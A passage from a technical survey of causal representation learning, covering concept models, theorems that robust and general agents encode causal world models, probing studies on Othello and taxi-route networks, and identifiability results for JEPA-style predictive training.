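If people have to choose the variables anyway, a learner could aim directly for those that people have words for. Concept-based models do this by predicting an outcome through intermediate quantities such as "cow" or "red", so that a person can see why the model gave its answer.

Labels alone do not guarantee that a model learns the intended concept. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, give the example of a model trained on photographs from Switzerland, which may associate "cow" with mountains and then fail to recognise cows elsewhere. They propose using a CRL method to learn separate variables from unlabelled data first, then using labels only to match those variables to concepts.

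The matching works by regression. For each concept, the method predicts the labels from all the learned variables at once, with a penalty that favours using few of them:

$$\hat\beta_i = \arg\min_\beta\; \tfrac1n\,\|C_i - \Phi\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_j \|\beta^j\|$$

Here $C_i$ holds the $n$ labels for concept $i$, $\Phi$ holds $p$ features computed from each learned variable, and $\beta^j$ is the weight given to variable $j$. The method then pairs concepts with variables to maximize the total weight. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, this finds the right pairs with high probability.

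With one feature per variable, the theorem requires the correlation between any two learned variables to stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. In the linked model, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have a correlation of 0.71, so the guarantee does not cover even that single arrow. The guaranteed number of labels is also conservative. It is about 2,500 for ten standardized variables with correlations below 0.036, a true weight of 1, label noise of 0.1 and a failure probability of at most 0.5% per concept. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Fokkema and colleagues report that the method worked with few labels in their experiments, even when the learned variables were not fully separated. A second version of the method allows any invertible change of units, but its guarantee applies only as the number of labels grows without limit.

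The main theory also assumes that each concept matches one true causal variable, apart from its units. "LDL" would qualify, but "total cholesterol" would not, because it combines two variables. An extension lets a concept depend on a group of variables, which would allow total cholesterol but also introduce the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines describe. A learner that reproduces human concepts will also reproduce the badly chosen ones. Both the main theory and the extension assume that the CRL step has already separated the variables, which the methods tested on the light tunnel and on the rendered scenes mostly failed to do.

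Contrasts between datasets can take the place of labels on every example, as when somebody selects photographs that share a background colour. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general account of learning from such contrasts. Each dataset has a known attribute $a$, such as an environment or a treatment. The attribute changes how often the hidden concepts $c$ take each value, and the concepts produce the observations. In their running example,

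$$p(c \mid a) \propto q(c)\,e^{\langle f(a),\,c\rangle}$$

where $q$ is a distribution common to all attributes and $f(a)$ states how strongly the attribute favours each concept. Comparing an attribute with a reference attribute $a_0$ removes $q$:

$$\log p(c\mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0) = \langle f(a) - f(a_0),\, c\rangle + \text{constant}$$

Under the theory's conditions, any two models that fit all the observed datasets can be turned into each other by relabelling the concepts in a way that preserves these differences. The fewer such relabellings there are, the more identifiable the concepts are.

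The same differences show when a model can be trusted on an attribute that was not in its training data. Yi and colleagues prove that two models that agree on the observed attributes also agree on a new one exactly when the relation between their differences extends to it. Suppose that one set of kitchen photographs is labelled "boiling", another "untidy" and a third neither, and that the effects of the two attributes on $f$ add up. The difference for a kitchen that is both boiling and untidy is then the sum of the two known differences, so the three sets determine the fourth. If people also leave pans to boil over in untidy kitchens, the effects do not add up, and the three sets no longer determine the fourth. Assuming that the effects add up is a judgement about kitchens, because the three sets are not enough to test it.

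### What people still have to supply

None of these approaches requires people to write down mechanisms, which is much of the labour in building a hand-written model, but they differ in how much people must specify about the variables.

| Approach | What people choose | What the data can then settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from interventions | Which experiments count as acting on one variable | The variables and the graph |
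| Causal abstraction | The coarse variables, a fine model to compare them with, and the interventions that matter | Whether the coarse model agrees with the fine one |
| Causal feature learning | The outcome, the fine actions to try, and how small a difference to ignore | The values of the new variable |
| Equivalence relative to a task | The goal, in terms that apply to the learned state | Variables up to differences that do not affect the goal |
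| Concepts from labels | The concepts, and a set of labelled examples | Which learned variable matches each concept |
| Concepts from contrasts | An attribute for each dataset, and how attributes combine | The concepts that the attributes change, and some unseen combinations |

The work these choices require grows at different rates. A causal feature learner needs a new round of experiments for each outcome of interest. Labelled concepts need examples for each word, though a few may be enough if the learned variables are well separated. A goal can be described briefly but is hard to connect to a learned state. For the robot at the table, somebody still has to find out which of the model's slots represents the red block and what units its position is in.

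## Must an agent that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

The methods described so far are designed to build a causal model. An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, could instead learn only what to do under each set of conditions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts, an observer who knew how it would act under every shift could work out the causal model of its environment, both the graph and the mechanisms, from that alone.

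### A guessing game

Suppose that a robot has to guess whether a kettle is hot ($Y=1$) or cold ($Y=0$). It scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and the kettle is hot 80% of the time. Somebody then changes the conditions by refilling the kettle with cold water with probability $q$. The robot knows $q$, but not whether the refill took place. It should guess "hot" as long as the kettle is more likely to be hot than cold, so its guess flips when

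$$0.8\,(1-q) = 0.5, \qquad \text{that is, at } q = 0.375$$

An observer who sees only the robot's guesses can raise $q$ until the guesses change, at $q = 0.375$, and then calculate that $P(Y=1) = 0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. The robot never reports a probability and may not store one.

The same method can show what causes what. Suppose the kettle has a lever that is down ($X=1$) half the time. The kettle is hot in 95% of cases when the lever is down and in 65% when it is up, which again makes 80% overall. The lever could be a switch that heats the water ($X \to Y$) or a gauge that hot water pushes down ($Y \to X$). Both produce the same records, so undisturbed observations can't tell them apart. The values of $q$ at which a good guesser changes its mind can:

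| What somebody does | Flip if the lever is a switch | Flip if the lever is a gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the lever down, and cools the water with probability $q$ | 0.47 | 0.375 |
| Holds the lever up, and cools the water with probability $q$ | 0.23 | 0.375 |
| Heats the water and leaves the lever alone, but with probability $q$ cools the water and holds the lever down | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Cools the water and leaves the lever alone, but with probability $q$ heats the water and holds the lever down | 0.33 | 0.11 |

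Holding the lever affects the water only if the lever is a switch. In that case, the flips at 0.47 and 0.23 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65. In the last two rows, the robot sees that the lever is down before it guesses, and we can work out from its guesses how often the lever goes down by itself. A switch is down half the time whether the water is hot or cold, whereas a gauge is down 59% of the time when the water is hot and 12.5% when it is cold.

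The observer can also recover mechanisms further up the causal chain. Suppose the lever is a switch controlled by a timer, and the robot's guess flips at 0.438 when the timer is on. The kettle was therefore hot with probability 0.89 before any refill. If $p$ is the probability that the timer pushes the lever down, then $0.65 + 0.30p = 0.89$, so $p = 0.8$. The observer has learned how the timer affects the lever from the robot's guesses about the water alone. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, describes the general argument as a similar induction, from the causes of the score to the causes of those causes, and so on.

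### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt's general setting has a set of variables with a causal graph, one decision by the agent, and a utility function that scores the outcome. Their two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect any environment variable that matters to the score, and that the best policy depends on the environment. Guessing a kettle's temperature meets the first assumption because the guess doesn't heat the water, but moving the kettle does not meet it. The second excludes cases where one decision is always best, since an agent could then adapt without knowing anything.

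The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are fixing the value, adding a constant to it, or swapping 0 and 1. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these changes, like the refill with probability $q$, and the loss of some of its inputs. Local interventions make sense whatever the true causal graph is, whereas making the lever's position depend on the water's temperature is impossible if the lever is a switch, because it would create a loop.

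An agent's regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. If $\Sigma$ is the set of all these shifts and $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy under the shift $\sigma$, then a regret of at most $\delta$ means that

$$E^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; E^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \qquad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma$$

where $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best policy under that shift.

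Theorem 1 states that, for almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that affect the score, directly or indirectly. The exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences, such as one variable changing only the spread of another when the score depends only on the second variable's average.

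**Theorem 2** allows some regret. An observer can then recover an approximate model in which every probability satisfies

$$\big|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\big| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when the regret is zero and grows linearly with it when it is small. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may leave out weak ones.

Theorem 3 is the converse: anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy under any soft intervention, for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. An approximate model gives policies whose regret is proportional to the model's error.

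In the guessing game, a regret of up to 0.05 lets the robot switch its guess at any point between $q = 0.34$ and $q = 0.41$. The observer's estimate of the 80% probability then lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If holding the lever changed the probability only from 0.78 to 0.82, the observer could miss the arrow. The errors also grow further upstream. With the same regret, the estimated effect of the timer on the lever could be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.96, when the true value is 0.8, even if the observer already knows exactly how the lever affects the water. The error is roughly proportional to the regret, but each weak link in a chain multiplies it.

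The theorems improve on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that the older theorem shows only that some best controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always taking the same action. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of that.

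### A test on simulated agents

Richens and Everitt turned the proof into an algorithm and tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The algorithm's task was to infer which variable caused the other, and their joint distribution, from only the agent's decisions under different interventions. To simulate imperfect agents, the researchers calculated the best decision and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was still within the regret bound.

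The regret bound is a share of the difference in expected score between the two decisions before any shift. At a bound of 30%, the algorithm still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimation errors seemed to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

This shows that the method tolerates agents far from perfect, at least in environments with two variables. The researchers computed the policies from the true causal model, so the result is not evidence about trained agents. Every environment also had an arrow between the two variables, in one direction or the other, so the test did not include unconnected variables.

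### How much the assumptions contain

One objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, because an agent that does well under every intervention on every relevant variable already behaves as if it knew the effects of all of them. Richens and Everitt reply that the policies seem to contain much less information than a causal model. The policies specify only the best decision under each shift, yet they determine every causal relation among the variables that matter, including hidden variables. Earlier results on transferring knowledge between environments, known as transportability theory, required the learner's assumptions to take the form of a causal graph. Richens and Everitt do not require this, and their result holds for any kind of agent.

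This reply shows that the theorem is not trivial, but an agent may face far fewer shifts than the theorem covers. If nobody ever touches the lever and the robot can't see it, the robot can perform perfectly knowing only the 80% figure. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The theorem also doesn't cover some changes, such as a new variable appearing in the environment or a change in which cases enter the data.

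The agent also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder. An agent that can adapt without being told about a shift could ignore the information, so the theorem covers it too. But such an agent needs some other way to detect the shift. A robot that can't see the kettle or the lever and doesn't know $q$ has to make the same guess whether the refill never happens or always happens, and that guess is bad in one of the two cases.

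*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) starts from a causal model and uses it to plan under unknown shifts. A POMDP is a standard model of decisions over time in which the agent can't observe the full state of the world. The planner tracks how likely each state is and how likely each possible shift is to have occurred. The paper proves that, even with shifts included, the value function is still made of flat pieces that together form a convex shape, a property that standard planning methods rely on. Like Theorem 3, this result shows how an agent could use a causal model to adapt, not that an adaptable agent must have one.

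For causal representation learning, the most important assumption is that the variables are given. The observer needs a list of them, knows the utility function and can say which variable each shift changes. None of the theorems addresses how to get from camera images to variables describing a kettle and a lever. Richens and Everitt write that their results justify CRL by showing that it is necessary for strong guarantees of robustness. But they prove only that the agent's behaviour has to match the causal relations among the variables that define the shifts. If somebody defines the shifts in terms of total cholesterol, the theorem gives no reason to use LDL and HDL instead.

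### Whether the model is inside the agent

When Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent has "learned" a causal model, they mean that its policy is informationally equivalent to one, so anyone who knows the whole policy could answer every question that can be answered from the causal model. This leaves open how the agent produces its decisions. A programmer could give the kettle robot a list of the flipping points from the table and an instruction to compare $q$ with the right entry. An observer could then recover the direction of the arrow, although the robot would contain nothing that looks like a graph.

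Such a robot might have no world model by the test of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, like the program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions from a lookup table. The list for the kettle is short only because it covers four kinds of shift. A network that handles far more shifts than it met in training can't have memorized the answers one by one, so it probably contains some reusable structure. But the theorem does not establish that this structure has separate parts for separate mechanisms.

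The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but if the training data don't determine the model, the agent can't learn it and can't generalize. Suppose the robot has seen only undisturbed kettles, and somebody now holds the lever up and refills the kettle with probability 0.3. If the lever is a switch, the kettle is hot with probability 0.46 and the robot should guess "cold". If the lever is a gauge, the probability is 0.56 and it should guess "hot". The robot's training data fit both cases, so no training method could guarantee the right guess without further assumptions.

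Limits on causal discovery are therefore also limits on adaptation. Richens and Everitt suggest using this connection to turn known impossibility results about causal discovery into impossibility results about transferring skills. The connection also shows which extra data would help. If somebody refilled the kettles with cold water and the robot could see their levers but not their temperatures, a gauge would be down only 12.5% of the time instead of 50%, while a switch would still be down 50% of the time.

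### Agents whose actions change the environment

Most agents that need a world model act on their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected their proof to extend to such cases, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that it does. Mediation means that the agent's decision affects the score through the environment, as when a driverless car changes lanes and alters the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the result to multi-step tasks with a partly hidden state.

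A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), works through an example with binary variables. The agent's decision $D$ affects $X$, and the question is whether $X$ affects $Y$. The agent scores a point if $D$ matches $Y$. The environment sets $X=0$ with probability $q$ and forces $Y=1$ otherwise, and the best decision flips at $q = 5/7$. At that point the two decisions score equally, so

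$$q\,\big(2P(Y{=}0 \mid do(X{=}0)) - 1\big) = 1 - q$$

which gives a probability of 0.7. Setting $X=1$ instead gives 0.1, so $X$ must affect $Y$. (The paper defines the score as "$D$ and $Y$", but its arithmetic rewards a match. With "and", choosing $D=1$ would never be the worse decision, so there would be no flip.)

The algorithm in this shorter paper needs an agent that makes the best decision under every shift, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on a version that allows regret. The observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects and what else affects those variables. Even then, the algorithm does not recover the mechanisms of the directly affected variables. For a robot, these mechanisms include how far a push moves a block, which is much of what people want a world model for.

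The method also works when several agents share an environment. If two agents work toward the same score and one adapts perfectly, an observer can hold the other's behaviour fixed, recover the causal model from the adaptable agent, and use it to calculate the other's best policy.

### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. It responds to a long-running argument about whether intelligent behaviour needs a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and many recent agents learn what to do without a built-in model.

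In their setting, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can eventually reach any other. The rules don't change over time. A world model here means the transition probabilities, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

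The proof again looks for a change of mind. Suppose a robot's push moves a block into the goal region 70% of the time. An observer offers it a choice: push 100 times and have at most $r$ successes, or push 100 times and have more than $r$. The most likely side changes at the median, 70 successes, so an ideal agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 70. The observer learns that the probability is about 0.70, to within roughly 0.01. For agents that make mistakes, the error of the recovered probability satisfies

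$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the agent handles goals of depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for the block is 0.07. The bound is about the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 1,001. We can therefore learn a lot about what an agent's policy encodes from its competence at long tasks, even if it usually fails.

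The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a push knocks the block off the table once in a thousand times, the bound at depth 101 is 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the fall. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that a push can do this, which matters for building reliable robots.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. To reach a state in the next step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

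Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of them. The algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Unlike the simulated agents in the 2024 study, these had learned from experience, but their environment was tiny and fully visible. The researchers say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and that they have not shown that an agent uses the encoded model to plan.

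Pursuing many goals also requires less causal knowledge than adapting to many environments. Suppose a kettle boils and whistles within the same time step. The transition probabilities are the probabilities of each combination of boiling and whistling after an action, and they are equally consistent with boiling causing whistling and with whistling causing boiling. A robot can use them to plan for any goal as long as nobody interferes with the kettle. If somebody blocks the whistle, the robot needs to know which causes which to predict whether the water will still boil.

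### What each side can take from the theorems

The theorems show that adaptive agents need the causal models that some researchers want to build deliberately. An agent whose behaviour doesn't match the true causal relations must do badly under some shift in the set, however well it performed in training. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that since no general agent can avoid learning a world model, researchers may as well design agents that learn one explicitly, which could make planning and inspection easier.

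People who expect causal structure to emerge from training can cite the same theorems, which hold whatever the agent's design or training. A large network that became robust after training on enough varied tasks would have to encode a causal model, without anyone choosing a mixing function, a sparsity penalty or a form for the mechanisms. Richens and Everitt think an observer could then extract a readable causal model from a capable agent. Whether ordinary training produces such networks is an empirical question, which researchers have studied using board games and language models.

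Extracting the causal model with the procedure in the proof would be laborious, because it recovers each variable's mechanism by fixing all the others. With 20 binary variables and no knowledge of which ones affect which, this means finding a separate flipping point for each of about 10 million combinations of settings. Richens and Everitt leave more efficient algorithms to future work. Someone would also have to describe every shift to the agent using variables they both understand, which brings back the problem of choosing those variables.

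## When does ordinary predictive training recover the world's variables?

Ordinary predictive training teaches a network to predict the next word, frame or move without giving it variables or a causal graph. Researchers have looked inside such networks to see whether they learned to represent the world's variables anyway, and more recently have proved theorems about when prediction must produce these representations.

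### Othello, street maps and orbits

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript listed the squares played, with no information about the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training on millions of randomly generated games, the network almost never predicted an illegal move.

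To test whether the network's internal activity encoded the state of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong on under 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when given an untrained network's activity. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe's output showed a flipped disc. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using this information to predict moves.

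Linear probes did much worse at first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black. If black and "mine" are +1 and white and "theirs" are −1, then a disc's colour is the product of "mine or theirs" and the colour of the player about to move, and a linear probe can't compute that product. The network represented the board well, but with different variables from the ones the researchers had chosen.

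Good predictions can also come from an incoherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and probes could read the taxi's location from them. The researchers then tested whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, and different continuations after routes that end at different junctions. The networks often failed these tests, and the street maps implied by their predictions contained streets that don't exist. When random detours replaced 1% of the turns, the share of valid routes from a network trained on shortest paths fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. Networks trained on random routes, which cover unusual situations, were more coherent.

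*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns something new. They trained a network to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did accurately, and then fine-tuned it on small amounts of data about the forces that produce the orbits. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, its force predictions should have followed Newton's law of gravitation, but the force laws that best described them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

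These were small networks, and current models are far more capable. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out the rules and goals by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. These scores are strong evidence against the claim that predictive models can't handle unfamiliar rules. But they measure the model together with its harness, and they don't show whether the model represents the rules as separate variables and mechanisms. The theorem that adaptable agents must encode a causal model doesn't settle this either,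 because it applies to agents that adapt to a complete set of known shifts, and the benchmark tests only a sample of games.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Probing can show that a variable is present in one network, but a theorem could show when training has to produce it. Most of the recent theorems concern joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA has an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers called a representation. Training makes the representation of one observation predict that of a related one, such as the next video frame. Because the model doesn't have to predict pixels, its representations can leave out details such as the exact pattern of steam above a kettle.

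This objective has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder always outputs the same numbers and the predictions are perfect. Researchers have several ways to prevent it. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a standard normal distribution, with independent components of mean 0 and variance 1.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain assumptions this recipe recovers the latent variables up to rotation. They assume that the $N$ latent variables are independent and normal, and that between two related observations each of them changes by the rule

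$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old and new values. The mixing function can be nonlinear. Let $h(z)$ be the representation of the observation that $z$ produces. LeJEPA minimizes the average squared distance between $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ while keeping $h(z)$ standard normal. The theorem states that this distance is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and that it reaches the minimum only if $h$ rotates or reflects the true variables.

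An example with one variable shows why the pairs matter. Let $h(z) = z$ when $z$ is between −1 and 1, and $h(z) = -z$ elsewhere. If $z$ is standard normal, so is $h(z)$, because the distribution is symmetric, and a collection of separate images would give no evidence against $h(z)$. But if $z$ moves from 0.95 to 1.05 between two frames, $h(z)$ jumps from 0.95 to −1.05, and the training objective penalizes such jumps.

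The general proof splits any candidate $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts account for shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of its variance, then its correlation across pairs is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho$$

When $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear function has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of 0.87. Nonlinear features are always less predictable, so the best representation is linear. The normality constraint then leaves only rotations and reflections.

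The theorem requires every variable to have the same $\rho$. Suppose a cup's position has $\rho = 0.99$ and its colour has $\rho = 0.9$. The quadratic feature of position then has a correlation of 0.98, which makes it more predictable than colour. A method that controls only variances and correlations would therefore do better by storing position and its quadratic feature and dropping colour. LeJEPA's full normality constraint excludes this shortcut because the two position features are not jointly normal, but the theorem does not cover cases where $\rho$ differs between variables.

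### Why the variables have to be normal

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds with independent variables, stable distributions and additive noise. They relax the constraint on the representation, requiring only that its components be uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the best representation is always linear in such a world, the world's variables must be normal.

The reason is easiest to see for one variable that changes in small random steps. If its long-run density is $p$, its most predictable features $\varphi$ satisfy

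$$\varphi'' + (\log p)'\,\varphi' = -\lambda\varphi$$

for some constant $\lambda$. For a linear feature, $\varphi = az + b$, the first term is zero. The equation then says that $(\log p)'$ is a linear function of $z$, so $\log p$ is quadratic and $p$ is a normal density.

Suppose instead that a cup drifts at random along a shelf 1 metre long and is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The most predictable feature is then $\cos(\pi z)$, where $z$ is the cup's distance in metres from the left end. It equals 1 at the left end, 0.71 at 25 cm and 0 in the middle. The feature decreases all the way along the shelf, so each value still corresponds to one position. But it changes by 0.29 over the first 25 cm and by 0.71 over the next 25 cm, so distances in the representation no longer match distances on the shelf.

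Real variables are rarely exactly normal. Klindt and colleagues argue that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a normal distribution, but they describe this as an argument and not as evidence. They also prove that small errors in training lead to small errors in recovery. If training misses the best possible distance by $\delta$, and the covariance of the representation differs from the ideal by $\varepsilon$, then for some rotation $Q$

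$$E\,\|h(z) - Qz\|^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.018$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.12, while the two variables have a total variance of 2. The bound covers imperfect training but still assumes that the variables are normally distributed.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the learned variables predicted the true ones with an $R^2$ above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables, compared with about 0.77 for predictions made directly from the observations. The encoder had the same type of architecture as the simulated mixing function, which made the task easier. At 4,096 variables the $R^2$ dropped to 0.66, but larger training batches restored it to 0.999.

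A test on a simulated two-joint robot arm produced a sharper contrast. When the researchers sampled the joint angles as the theory requires, LeJEPA reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they used recordings of the arm carrying out its task, the overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. Both cases used the same kind of physics and images, but an arm that moves towards goals visits a narrow and uneven range of positions. The taxi networks trained on random routes had the same advantage over those trained only on shortest paths.

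### Planning with blended variables

A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it doesn't affect plans that depend only on them. Suppose a robot has to make a scene match a photograph. It can encode the current scene and the photograph, then look for actions that bring the two representations together. If the representation is a rotation of the true variables, the distance to the goal is the same as in the true variables.

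Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the learned representation gives the same actions and costs as planning in the true variables, provided the costs do not change under rotation and the robot knows the transitions between states. On the robot arm, they compared straight-line plans between 30 random pairs of start and goal positions. Plans from the encoder trained on normal samples were statistically indistinguishable from plans in the true joint angles. Plans from the encoder trained on task recordings had higher costs.

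The guarantee fails as soon as a task singles out one variable. Let $p$ be the position of a cup and $c$ its colour, in standard units, and suppose that the learned variables are

$$a = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{p - c}{\sqrt2}$$

Since $p = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $c = (a-b)/\sqrt2$, raising $a$ by 1 while holding $b$ fixed changes both the position and the colour by about 0.71. To move the cup without changing its colour, a controller would have to change $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, and it could not learn this from the training data. An objective such as "reach position 2, whatever the colour" also changes under rotation.

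This ambiguity is much smaller than the one that separate images leave. A rotation of eight variables has 28 unknown angles, and eight labelled scenes would usually determine them if the representation were exact.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes independent variables that each depend only on their own past, so it cannot describe one variable affecting another, as when a kettle heats a room. It does not cover actions either, and Klindt and colleagues leave both causal links and actions to future work. The theorem therefore guarantees a usable description of a simple world's state, but not the causal links needed to predict the effects of changing it.

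### Using the pixels to undo the rotation

*DSReg* starts from a representation that is already correct up to rotation and looks for the rotation that separates the variables. To do this, it uses how the observations depend on each variable. No test on the distribution of the representation can find the right rotation, because rotation doesn't change a standard normal distribution.

A latent variable's footprint is the set of pixels it affects. Suppose a scene has five pixels, the position of a cup affects three of them, and the lighting affects all five. The true variables have $3 + 5 = 8$ dependences. If we replace them with two blends of position and lighting, each blend affects all five pixels, for a total of 10. The method therefore looks for the rotation with the fewest dependences.

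The paper proves that this recovers each variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables have the same footprint and influences do not cancel out. Earlier theorems based on sparsity excluded cases like this one, where one footprint contains another, although lighting and camera settings often produce such cases.

The cancellation condition requires that no fixed combination of a pixel's responses to different variables is zero in every scene. This fails whenever a reading depends linearly on two variables, because some combination of its responses is then always zero. For example, the unlinked model with readings $2U_1 + U_2$ and $U_1 + 2U_2$ has four dependences, but a rotation can align one new variable with the first reading and reduce the count to three. The method would select this wrong answer, so its guarantee relies on nonlinear mixing.

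Identical footprints may also be common in ordinary images. If a cup can appear anywhere in the picture, its horizontal position, vertical position and colour can each affect any pixel. All three have the same footprint under the paper's definition, and the theorem does not separate them.

In practice, the method estimates how the observations near each of $m$ sample points change with the representation, which gives a matrix $B_a$ for each point. It then minimizes

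$$\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^m \|B_a R^\top\|_1$$

over rotations $R$. This adds up the sizes of the dependences instead of counting them, so it is easier to optimize but does not exactly match the theorem. It can be applied to a network that has already finished training, and because a rotation loses no information, predictions based on the full representation stay as good as before.

In experiments on images from simple renderers, the method matched a rotation fitted with the true labels at separating the variables. Standard methods that used only the representation left the variables mixed. The method also helped in all six tests that required acting through a few variables, such as editing one property of a scene. When two variables were designed to have identical footprints, it recovered them only as a pair, as the theory predicts. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and the results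 were worse on a dataset where the initial training had not recovered the variables up to rotation.

### Learning from actions

An agent's own actions give a predictive model a different kind of information. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) studies a JEPA that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. Its theory allows causal links between variables, as long as each variable depends only on the previous values of its causes and not on other variables in the same time step.

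The objective rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the next representation and for keeping as much information as possible in the representations. The theorem states that the best solution recovers each of $d$ variables, up to order and units, if at least $2d+1$ actions change the mechanisms in sufficiently different ways. iVAE needs the same number of contexts when contexts can change the mean and variance of each variable, and the actions serve the same purpose as those recorded contexts.

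Suppose that each mechanism has normal noise, with a mean $f_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that may depend on the action. The theorem then compares two quantities per variable across actions:

$$-\frac{s_i - f_i}{\sigma_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If actions change only the means, the second quantity stays constant, and the condition fails no matter how many actions there are. For example, a robot that pushes a block harder changes how far the block moves on average, but may not change how unpredictable the movement is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery might still be possible. But in simulations, recovery was worse when actions affected only the means or only the variances.

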